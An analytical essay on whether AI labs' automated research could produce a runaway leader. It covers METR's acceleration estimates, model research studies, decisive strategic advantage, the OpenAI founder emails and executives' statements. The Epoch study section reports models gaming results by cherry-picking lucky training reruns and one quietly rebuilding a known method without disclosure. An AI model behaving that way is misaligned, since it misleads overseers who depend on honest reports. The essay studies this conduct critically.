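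The evidence about judgement is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. But at another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already a good one, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 percent of the time.

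Work that AI can't yet do limits the speed of the whole lab. Anthropic found that once Claude was writing most of the code, the people who had to review it became a bottleneck. Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. If AI makes 80 percent of a lab's work eight times faster, the lab as a whole moves 3.3 times faster. Even if AI did that 80 percent instantly, the lab would move only five times faster. The tenfold speed-up in the example is out of reach until AI takes over at least 90 percent of the work.

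### The threshold in the prospectus

Benzinga (2026) reported that, as of August 2026, Anthropic did not yet believe AI was making its research twice as fast. The company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

On 2 November Anthropic amended its share prospectus, adding a warning that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted by Rijo). Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet this definition, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. Mowshowitz reads the original prospectus as already putting self-improvement at the centre of the business plan.

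According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews, Anthropic had not yet judged any current model to have crossed the threshold at which AI significantly speeds up R&D. Anthropic also said it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight. If Anthropic keeps people in charge and a rival doesn't, the steps that depend on people will limit Anthropic's speedup more than the rival's, by Amdahl's law.

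Three days after the amendment, METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, published the results of an eleven-week study inside Anthropic, based on internal data and interviews with about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

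METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already over the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the "dramatic acceleration" line. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

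At twice the old pace, a six-month lead equals one year of progress at the old pace, not five. Reaching even that pace seems to have taken a large increase in research. Cotra divides progress into growth in computing power and improvement in methods. If the two used to contribute equally, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. In Cotra's simple model, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times the research labour if the computing power for experiments stays fixed. After also allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find, she estimates about ten times the labour, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff have informally put the figure at about twelve times.

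By the same arithmetic, the tenfold example would take 19², or 361, times the labour, because methods would have to improve 19 times as fast. Copies of a model could supply that much labour, but running each copy takes computing power that the lab could otherwise use for experiments.

Cotra nevertheless thinks the acceleration could reinforce itself very quickly, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

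### Research that models can't do alone

Two studies from the same summer and autumn tested whether models can carry out a whole research project, and in both they did badly.

Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. Neither had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement over an existing method, but its method made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for this and excluded gains that fell outside the task, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

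Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the luckiest ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. A lab that used such an agent would have to check everything the agent reported, which would use up the human time it was supposed to save.

Newer models that seemed to know the SDPO paper from their training data did not fully solve the task either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several poor results. The models therefore also had trouble carrying out the idea, even when they seemed to know it.

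For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues obtained two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and chips for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, with scores of two and one out of six.

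The agents did all the engineering without human help. They also proposed research directions much like those of the original authors, but dismissed them after tests on small, artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats and continued. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in almost all the same ways.

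Neither study is large. Epoch used one method as its target. Kirgis and colleagues used two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Newer models have since replaced the ones both teams tested, and Epoch expects quick progress.

The results are compatible with METR's. A model that fails at a whole project can still make a person's research much faster by writing the code and running the experiments, and the mechanism in the table needs only a speed-up. But while people still choose the problems and decide which results to trust, they limit how fast a lab can go. A runaway lead like the one in the example probably needs models that are good at this judgement too. The Kirgis study suggests that judgement was the agents' greatest weakness, and Anthropic's own evidence is also thinnest on this skill.

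### Compute and experiments

Experiments take computing power however quickly somebody thinks of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

Ten times the labour then gives only about 3.5 times the progress. To get ten times the progress, a lab also needs ten times the computing power. Anthropic would therefore have had good reason to spend more on experiments as AI made its researchers more productive. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli is counting the computing power used for research. When he includes it, he estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

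If he is right, a follower can partly make up for a weaker model by buying more computing power. In his formula, a lab that gets half as much labour from its AI can match the leader's pace with about 2.3 times the computing power for experiments. Few companies could afford that, but Google might.

### Leaks and copies

Rivals can also learn from the leader. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Researchers who change jobs carry some of this knowledge with them, whatever a company redacts.

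Published ideas spread even faster. In the summer, SDPO was so new that Epoch could build a test around models whose training data didn't include it. By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released models that apparently had been trained on it. If methods matter more than the models that found them, a leading firm has to stop publishing its methods to stay ahead.

A follower can also train its model on the answers of the leader's model, gaining some of its ability without repeating the research. This works only with models the leader sells, and a lab can sell one model while its own researchers use a better one. Mowshowitz points out that the case for steady acceleration at Anthropic depends on unreleased models, since the public ones could equally fit a single jump. Copying is therefore a weak defence against a lead that comes from faster research.

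Followers were still keeping up in at least one field, cybersecurity, in October. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Goldstein and Salib gave about the same delay for models in general, based on evidence from 2024. The two figures measure different things, but comparing them gives no sign that the delay is growing, even though the leaders seem to have sped up. This is consistent with the table's results for a follower that also speeds up.

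### Rivals that speed up together

A leader gains most if it speeds up long before anyone else does. OpenAI seems to be speeding up at about the same time as Anthropic. The Decoder reports that OpenAI says its researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol at every stage of development, from debugging to running experiments. OpenAI also says Sol handled part of the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

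If Anthropic had progressed at 1.9 times the old pace for a year while its rivals stayed at the old pace, it would have gained about eleven months on them, measured at the old pace. Yet in October its best public model was level with OpenAI's, and Google was close behind. Anthropic may have started the year somewhat behind, and it may be holding back stronger models, though its rivals may be holding back stronger models too.

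METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible reasons. Tests may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent acceleration look greater than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Neither reason gives much support to the idea that Anthropic is pulling far ahead of its competitors. The simplest explanation for the close rankings is that the other leading labs have sped up too.

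A lab with a short lead has little time to shut out its rivals. If the leader is three weeks ahead when its progress becomes ten times faster, it makes thirty weeks of progress at the old pace before the second lab speeds up too. For a lab ten months behind, the gap would grow to more than eight years of progress at the old pace before it sped up, and it might lose its customers and investors in the meantime. Recursive self-improvement is therefore more likely to separate the few leading labs from everyone else than to produce a single winner among them.

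## Would the winner control more than a market?

Some people in AI think the leader stands to win much more than sales. Suppose one company had AI far better than anyone else's at persuasion, hacking and weapons design. The company could sway elections, choose which governments to help, and shape institutions that outlast everyone now alive. The runner-up might still be solvent, but it would have no say in any of this, and its founders might feel they had lost everything they cared about.

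No lab in 2026 has a lead anywhere near that large. If AI that improves AI produced such a lead, several labs would probably share it. But if a single company could get that far ahead, the size of the market would no longer limit the prize for coming first.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The usual name for this idea, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. Bostrom thought the chance of one depended heavily on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the change took days, the leading project could finish before the next one started, but several projects would probably go through it together if it took decades.

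A company could have unusual power without coming close to world domination. According to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Meta has already set up four political action committees to fight state-level AI regulation and plans to spend $65 million in 2026. A lab with much better AI than its rivals might have far more money for such campaigns, and officials might come to depend on its engineers.

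The contest for influence is winner-take-most if the winner merely has more influence than anyone else, because the loser can still lobby, publish and sell. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could decide what the loser gets to keep.

### The OpenAI emails

OpenAI's founders worried about who would control AI before they had anything to sell. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their private emails, which came out through Musk's lawsuit against the company. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment". The plan was meant to spread the power of AI, but where the right use wasn't obvious, five people would decide: Altman,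 Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires.

Musk was most afraid of DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news", because he believed it wanted "one mind to rule the world". Bostrom may have influenced these fears. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* says, without giving a source, that Musk and Altman had both read his book *Superintelligence* and met him by the end of 2015.

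By 2017 the founders also feared one another. They had realised that they would need billions of dollars to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, and they were planning a for-profit company to raise the money. According to an account OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the role of chief executive. He proposed a board of twelve, or sixteen "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". He expected to control the company at first but said that this would change quickly.

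On 20 September two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, and thought it made no sense to build a company that let Musk do the same. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

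OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was fighting Musk in court, but ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also traces the "absolute control" email to the court case. Private messages between founders are better evidence of what they believed than a pitch to investors would be. The founders' fear of dictatorship seems sincere, but they were also bargaining over shares, and Sutskever and Brockman admitted in the same email that the hope of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions.

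### The light cone

In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* explains that investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In its announcement, OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to generate "orders of magnitude" more value than the investors and employees could receive under the cap.

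Altman's best-known description of the prize, usually given the same date, is his often-quoted reported remark that OpenAI might capture the "light cone of all future value". In physics, an event's future light cone is everything it could ever affect, given that nothing travels faster than light. Taken literally, the phrase covers everything of value that anyone will ever create, anywhere people or their machines can reach. The remark mostly circulates secondhand, so OpenAI's announcement is firmer evidence that the company expected a prize too large for ordinary investors to own.

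In May 2025, however, Altman wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many good AGI companies, according to Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI can not have money both ways* (2025). This new view was convenient, since removing the cap would please investors, but it also fit the market by then, as many labs had surpassed GPT-4.

### Why control is different from profit

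An investor who is unsure which lab will win can buy shares in all of them and profit from whichever succeeds, but can't secure control over the future in the same way. A small shareholder in the winning company has no real say over whom its AI serves or what it refuses to do, and even a large one might have little. In an October 2022 text message that OpenAI published, the sender says the capped-profit structure let the board cancel all equity if safety required it.

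Insurance doesn't help either, because an insurer pays out money, which would be poor compensation for losing any influence over the long-run future. OpenAI has warned investors in its for-profit arm that it may be hard to know what role money will play after AGI. A founder who can't hedge against losing can protect herself only by improving her chance of winning.

The prize can also motivate a founder who expects no profit. Suppose she cares only about avoiding catastrophe and values a future without one at 100, whoever builds the AI. She thinks the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if her own lab wins and 25 percent if her rival wins. Her prize for winning, W, is then 95 and her prize for losing, L, is 75, so the prize gap is 20.

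If her rival has the opposite opinion of the two labs, he also sees a gap of 20. The two founders want the same thing and still race, because each thinks the other is reckless. If they agreed that the risk was 15 percent whoever won, there would be no gap and neither would have this reason to race.

This motive has a limit. If the founder cuts so many corners that her own lab's risk also reaches 25 percent, she gains nothing by winning. But she won't notice when she reaches that point if she underestimates her own risks, which is an easy mistake for someone who already sees herself as the careful one.

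She may also tell herself that a lead will let her slow down later. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument for the United States in 2024, saying it could use part of a healthy lead to make AI safe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that he assumed the leader would treat safety as an important goal, and they see little sign that the current US administration does. The same objection applies to a company. A lead that took years of racing to build is hard to give up, particularly if the second-place lab is only a few weeks behind.

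### Zuckerberg's case for a balance of power

In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out the opposing view in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He agrees that a monopoly on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would be dangerous, but his solution is to give superintelligence to everyone. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, a single owner of superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

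Zuckerberg also argues that no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people's values conflict and any one system would have to favour some over others. He wants billions of people to have agents that pursue their users' goals, and several labs to have models with different values, so that they all check one another. He thinks the most dangerous thing a lab can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself. In Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralisation worries him more than any specific risk that others raise.

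OpenAI's founders once held nearly the same position. In March 2016 Brockman wrote that many agents of about equal ability "could keep any one bad actor in check". Sutskever had already reasoned that if unsafe AI is easier to build than safe AI, and its abilities then grow very fast, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build it first. He thought OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI.

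Billions of people could use a company's AI every day and have no more control over the company than they have over their bank. The company decides what the model will refuse to do, how much computing power each customer gets and at what price, and when to replace the model. If a customer wanted to sue Meta with a superintelligent AI lawyer supplied by Meta, the company could limit what that lawyer did and might have a better model for its own lawyers.

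Open weights are a partial answer, because a company can't take back a model that people have downloaded. Meta has promised to release some of its models this way. But people need computing power to run a large model, and they can't know whether Meta is using a better one internally. Zuckerberg concedes that the heads of all frontier labs have "extensive authority over model releases". He is limiting his own power somewhat, though without giving any to users, by letting Meta's independent directors approve the company's safety criteria for releases and check that each release meets them.

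He also concedes that self-improving AI could upset the balance. It might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. A lab with 1 percent of the world's computing power would then have the equivalent of 100 units, while everyone else together had 99. Zuckerberg hopes that several labs will reach this stage at about the same time, and he wants companies that favour individuals to build enough computing power to keep up. A balance among the leading labs is plausible, since they seem to be speeding up together. But it would include only a few companies, which is far from giving everyone power.

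Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power and largely ignores whether anyone can control the systems. He notes that the proposals in Zuckerberg's essay closely match Meta's commercial interests, and asks how a balance of power would deal with an engineered pandemic. Giving each side in a trial a superintelligent lawyer helps because both sides get a chance to respond, but one person with a new virus might do irreversible harm before anyone else's AI could help. For biology, Zuckerberg mainly proposes controlling dangerous materials and developing cures faster, which could work but doesn't depend on giving everyone the same AI.

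Zuckerberg's philosophy still gives him a reason to want to win. He writes that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, so if they lead, institutions will gain power at the expense of individuals. He too thinks society will be worse off if his rivals come first.

### What a government can take away

A lab that gained enormous power would still have to deal with the government of the country where it operates. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had disclaimed any licensing requirement and called only for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare,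 which described the Anthropic episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), thinks the government has nonetheless created a licensing system in practice.

Anthropic couldn't sell its best products for nineteen days, so the US government was still stronger than the company. But taking a model off the market doesn't by itself stop the company from using it, and a company seeking a decisive advantage might not want to sell its best model anyway.

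Labs seem to have more freedom in what they do internally. In August OpenAI paused some internal work with its Astra model because the model might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Platformer says this was the first time an AI company publicly announced limits on its internal use of a model. OpenAI was following its own safety framework, and a company that wanted to move faster could have written a looser one.

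A government might not let a company keep a decisive advantage. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project they thought was close to superintelligence. Brockman seems to have expected something similar. In July 2017 he sent Musk a three-step plan for OpenAI that went from nonprofit to for-profit company and ended with "Government project (when: ??)".

Officials would have to notice in time. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. The June withdrawal suggests officials will act once they see a model they consider dangerous. They would have more warning if labs gave the government copies of new models during training, as Zuckerberg has proposed.

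Coming first might still be an advantage even if the government took over. A government in a hurry would probably build on the best model available and keep the people who understood it. Those people would have some influence over what followed, while the second lab's staff might have none. The leading lab's founder would lose control of the company but would still be better off than if the lab had come second.

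Nationalisation could also create a new danger. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence might empower a dictator at home. A founder who feared this outcome would have a reason to keep the technology from the government, or to make sure several labs had it.

### Could a winner use its lead?

Rendall and colleagues, writing mainly about the United States and China, say a key issue is whether the winner of an AI race could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. For example, AI might locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence. Either might leave the rival unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and so unable to deter an attack.

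The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to steal any advantage before it matters. The rival might also attack before the leader was ready. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear state going to war over what looked like harmless research, but they think the danger would grow if an explosion in AI ability were plainly under way. They conclude that the outcome is very hard to predict.

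A company also has no army, and its data centres are in a country whose police can enter them and whose grid powers them. It would have to win over its own government, or hide its progress until the government could no longer stop it. Even a brilliant design for a weapon or a factory has to go through procurement and production, which Rendall and colleagues note as a reason sceptics expect slower change. Hacking and persuasion need less physical equipment, so they seem the most likely ways for a company to gain power quickly.

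A company therefore looks unlikely to dominate the world unless a government helps it or fails to notice. It is much more likely to gain great political influence, and the founders of the second-place lab could reasonably hate to lose that. They could still rely on courts, voters and other companies, so they would have less to fear than the phrase "light cone of all future value" implies.

The winner would also have to control its own AI. Rendall and colleagues' third risk, after being overtaken and starting a war, is that superintelligence escapes human control. The company that built it would then have no more say in the future than the companies it had beaten. In January 2018, after Musk had warned that everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance", Brockman wrote to him, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He added that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world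 in a close race.

Suppose a founder can double her chance of winning, from 30 to 60 percent, by rushing. If rushing also halves the chance that she could control the resulting AI, from 80 to 40 percent, her chance of both winning and staying in control is 24 percent either way. But rushing raises the chance that her lab builds an AI nobody controls from 6 to 36 percent.

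## Do AI companies believe that losing would be fatal?

AI executives often talk about the race, but some of that talk is salesmanship. Statements in a share prospectus deserve the most weight, because investors can sue over false ones. Spending is the next best evidence, since few companies waste billions to make a point. Interviews are weaker evidence because executives risk little by exaggerating in them, and secondhand remarks are weaker still.

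The beliefs of a few people matter most. Anthropic's seven co-founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to its prospectus, although a separate trust elects a majority of the directors. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. If these people feared for their companies, shareholders who didn't share that fear could do little about it.

### Anthropic's prospectus

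Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's prospectus in October 2026 and concluded that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic had used the phrase in June to mean recursive self-improvement. If Mowshowitz is right, the company has told investors that it can't succeed commercially without recursive self-improvement.

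The claim about rivals is his summary, not a quotation, and "lose" could mean anything from a smaller market share to closure. Prospectuses also exaggerate danger. American law makes a company liable for leaving out an important risk, so its lawyers list whatever might go wrong. Anthropic's list fills about 94 of roughly 300 pages, according to Nolan. Nearly every company that sells shares warns that competitors might beat it, including companies in no particular trouble, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely managers think that is.

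But a general warning about competition would have satisfied the lawyers, and this one seems to name a specific threat. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible, which would give it little reason to invent an unusual danger. The prospectus is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders think they must automate their research to stay competitive.

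A company can believe that losing would be fatal without expecting a single winner. Several labs could automate their research in the same year and all stay in business. A lab with this belief would be afraid to slow down alone, but it could be willing to slow down if every other lab did too.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He evidently thinks a lab that slowed down alone would lose some of its commercial advantage.

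Amodei doesn't describe second place as the end of Anthropic, however. He hopes that a careful company can raise industry standards by example, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that this works better if the company is leading, but adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent if it isn't. He also denies that a "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He does say that some rivals must not come first, but these are authoritarian states.

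### What the spending shows

In September 2025, on the podcast *Access*, Zuckerberg explained why Meta was investing so heavily. He accepted that AI might be a bubble, like the railways or the internet companies of the 1990s. Misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, he said, but he thought investing too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence became possible in three years, a company that had planned for five would be "out of position", as Lazarus (2025) reports in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*.

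This sounds like a man who is terrified of losing, but a simple calculation shows how little it reveals. Suppose Meta can spend an extra $200 billion now. If superintelligence arrives late, Meta has wasted the money. If it arrives early, the spending saves Meta from a loss of D, in billions of dollars, that it would have suffered by being unprepared. Let q be the chance that it arrives early. On average, the spending pays if

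qD > (1 − q) × 200.

If Zuckerberg thinks there is a 50 percent chance of an early arrival, D only has to exceed $200 billion. If he thinks the chance is 10 percent, D has to exceed $1,800 billion, nearly the company's entire value at the time. Outsiders can't tell from the budget alone whether he sees a fair chance of a moderate loss or a small chance of near-ruin.

But Zuckerberg also acknowledged that Meta's survival doesn't depend on AI's success, according to a paraphrase by Lazarus. He said it was an "open question" how far OpenAI and Anthropic could keep raising money, partly because that depends on economic conditions outside their control. Meta can be bold because it could survive a mistake, and Rani Molla of Sherwood News quotes him as saying that the risk "at least for a company like Meta" was probably in being too timid.

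Meta had committed at least $600 billion through 2028, though its finance chief said this also covered American business operations and new staff. Even after a generous deduction for those, Meta was planning to spend an enormous amount on AI without fearing for its existence, so huge budgets are poor evidence that a company expects losing to be fatal.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apparently saw no conflict between spending heavily on AI and expecting several winners. In May 2025 a podcast host told him that everyone thinks there is one winner and the rest are losers. Pichai replied, "I think all of us are going to do well", Lake (2025) reports in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says there won’t be just one winner*. Google was then planning capital spending of $75 billion for the year, against the $58 billion that analysts had expected, and the figure more than doubled by 2026. Pichai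 had told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was far greater than the risk of investing too much.

His optimism may have been partly tactical, since Google had an obvious reason to describe AI as a field with room for everyone. A judge had ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and in May 2025 the court was hearing arguments about the remedy. Pichai also said that some of the biggest winners might not exist yet, and pointed out that Google appeared only in 1998, long after the internet began. That is less reassuring for an established company, because Google took most of the search market from firms that had started earlier.

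Google's dealings with Anthropic are better evidence of how it views losing than its budget is. Anthropic's commitment to buy computing power from Google's cloud grew by almost $7 billion in the week between the first and second versions of the prospectus, Rijo reports. If Google's managers thought only one lab would survive, they would be supplying a leading competitor with what it needed most. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it earns something if Anthropic wins, but that hedge makes sense only for a company that sees losing mainly as a financial loss.

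Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has described the race in even less desperate terms. In 2023, after adding OpenAI's technology to Microsoft's search engine, he called Google the "800-pound gorilla" and said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance" (Lake quotes both remarks). In February 2025, he argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that business customers would insist on more than one supplier and that open models would constrain closed ones. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and sells access to many companies' models, so it would do well in the market he describes. But he may also believe his argument, since Microsoft built a large cloud business despite Amazon's long head start.

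Sales growth is a simpler explanation for Anthropic's spending than fear. By Rijo's figures, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier. Even a company with no rivals would rent much more computing power if its sales grew that fast. Anthropic's purchase commitments also span about two decades. Managers who expected all but one lab to fail soon would sign such contracts only if they were confident that their own lab would survive.

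The timing of AI companies' fundraising might be more revealing than the amount. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to sell shares as a battle for computing power, in which the first to sell would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and staff. Managers who agreed would hurry to sell shares before a rival took the available money. But this is Bloomberg's account, and companies also like to sell shares when prices are high. Google had no urgent need for cash, but Axios reported in June that it also planned to raise money, seeking $80 billion for its AI build-out.

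Spending that makes sense only as part of a race would help distinguish fear of a rival from ordinary ambition. For example, a lab might buy chips it couldn't yet use to keep them from a competitor, or keep investing after its sales had stopped growing. Because demand has grown rapidly, clear cases have been hard to find so far.

### OpenAI's code red

On 1 December 2025 Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red", according to the *Wall Street Journal* and The Information. Google had released its Gemini 3 model two weeks earlier to excellent reviews. Altman postponed work on advertising, on agents for shopping and health, and on a personal assistant called Pulse, so that more people could improve ChatGPT.

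The memo is better evidence than an interview because Altman wrote it for his own employees, though he must have known that it could leak. It shows that he took Google seriously enough to rearrange the company's work within days. But advertising, a new source of income, was among the things he put off, and a chief executive who expected to run out of money soon would have hurried it along. Altman seems to have been more worried about losing users, which could threaten OpenAI later if investors took it as a sign of decline.

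Later that month, on the *Big Technology* podcast, Altman described such alarms as fairly low-stakes and said he expected to declare one or two a year for a long time. He had good reason to sound calm, since investors and customers were listening. But "code red" is a common phrase in Silicon Valley. Google's managers had declared their own in December 2022, after ChatGPT appeared, and three years later Google was alarming OpenAI. A manager can use the phrase for a serious competitive problem without thinking that the company is about to die.

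OpenAI's founders also once said publicly that they could accept losing. In its 2018 charter, the company promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI risked little by promising this at the time, because no such project was close and the company had little to give up. Still, the promise suggests that the founders then cared more about who won than about keeping OpenAI in the race, which fits their earlier private emails.

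The most dramatic statement is also the worst sourced. In a 2024 podcast, the investor Gavin Baker said that Google co-founder Larry Page had evidently told people inside the company many times that he would rather go bankrupt than lose the AI race. Baker did not claim to have heard this himself. Page had stopped running the company in 2019, though he keeps a large share of the shareholder votes.

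If Page did say that he would rather bankrupt Google than lose, he must have thought that the company could lose and survive. The remark would show how badly he wanted to win, and perhaps how much of Google's money he was willing to risk, but not that he expected losing to bankrupt the company.

### Who gains from talk of survival?

AI labs often say they are fighting for survival, but this doesn't show that they believe it, because the claim is useful to them. A lab that needs money can tell investors that the winner will take everything and that it will win. Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors came close to this. A lab that wants government help can say that if it loses, someone worse will control the future, and a lab that wants to skip a safety test can say that it has no time.

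In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), the technology writer Cory Doctorow argues that the labs' real fear is losing customers to rivals, not the fear they talk about. Customers can change chatbots at almost no cost. At a trade fair in Las Vegas, he asked makers of AI gadgets what they would do if their supplier raised its prices, and they all said they could switch with a click. A rival will soon have something better, so a lab that has just finished an expensive model has to start on the next one immediately. Doctorow calls this a "Red Queen's race", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

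The labs could escape the race by agreeing not to compete, but antitrust law forbids that, and Chinese open-weight models, which Doctorow puts four months behind, would take their customers. He suspects that talk of dangerous superintelligence is a way to get the government to permit such an agreement and keep the Chinese models out. On this theory, the labs sincerely fear one another but exaggerate their fear of AI. The race he describes threatens their survival because none of them can keep a lead for long, so his argument doesn't support the idea of a single winner.

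Some of Doctorow's premises look too strong. He writes that the labs lose money on every new customer, but Anthropic reported an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter of 2026. The gadget makers he describes can probably switch more easily than a bank that has built its procedures around one company's agents. But Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, which is what Doctorow would expect him to say.

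A sincere lab would also ask for coordination. In the earlier example, where two labs take a shortcut that leaves both worse off, each would gain from an agreement to stop, but antitrust law might prevent one. The request therefore doesn't show whether Amodei is worried about AI, competition, or both.

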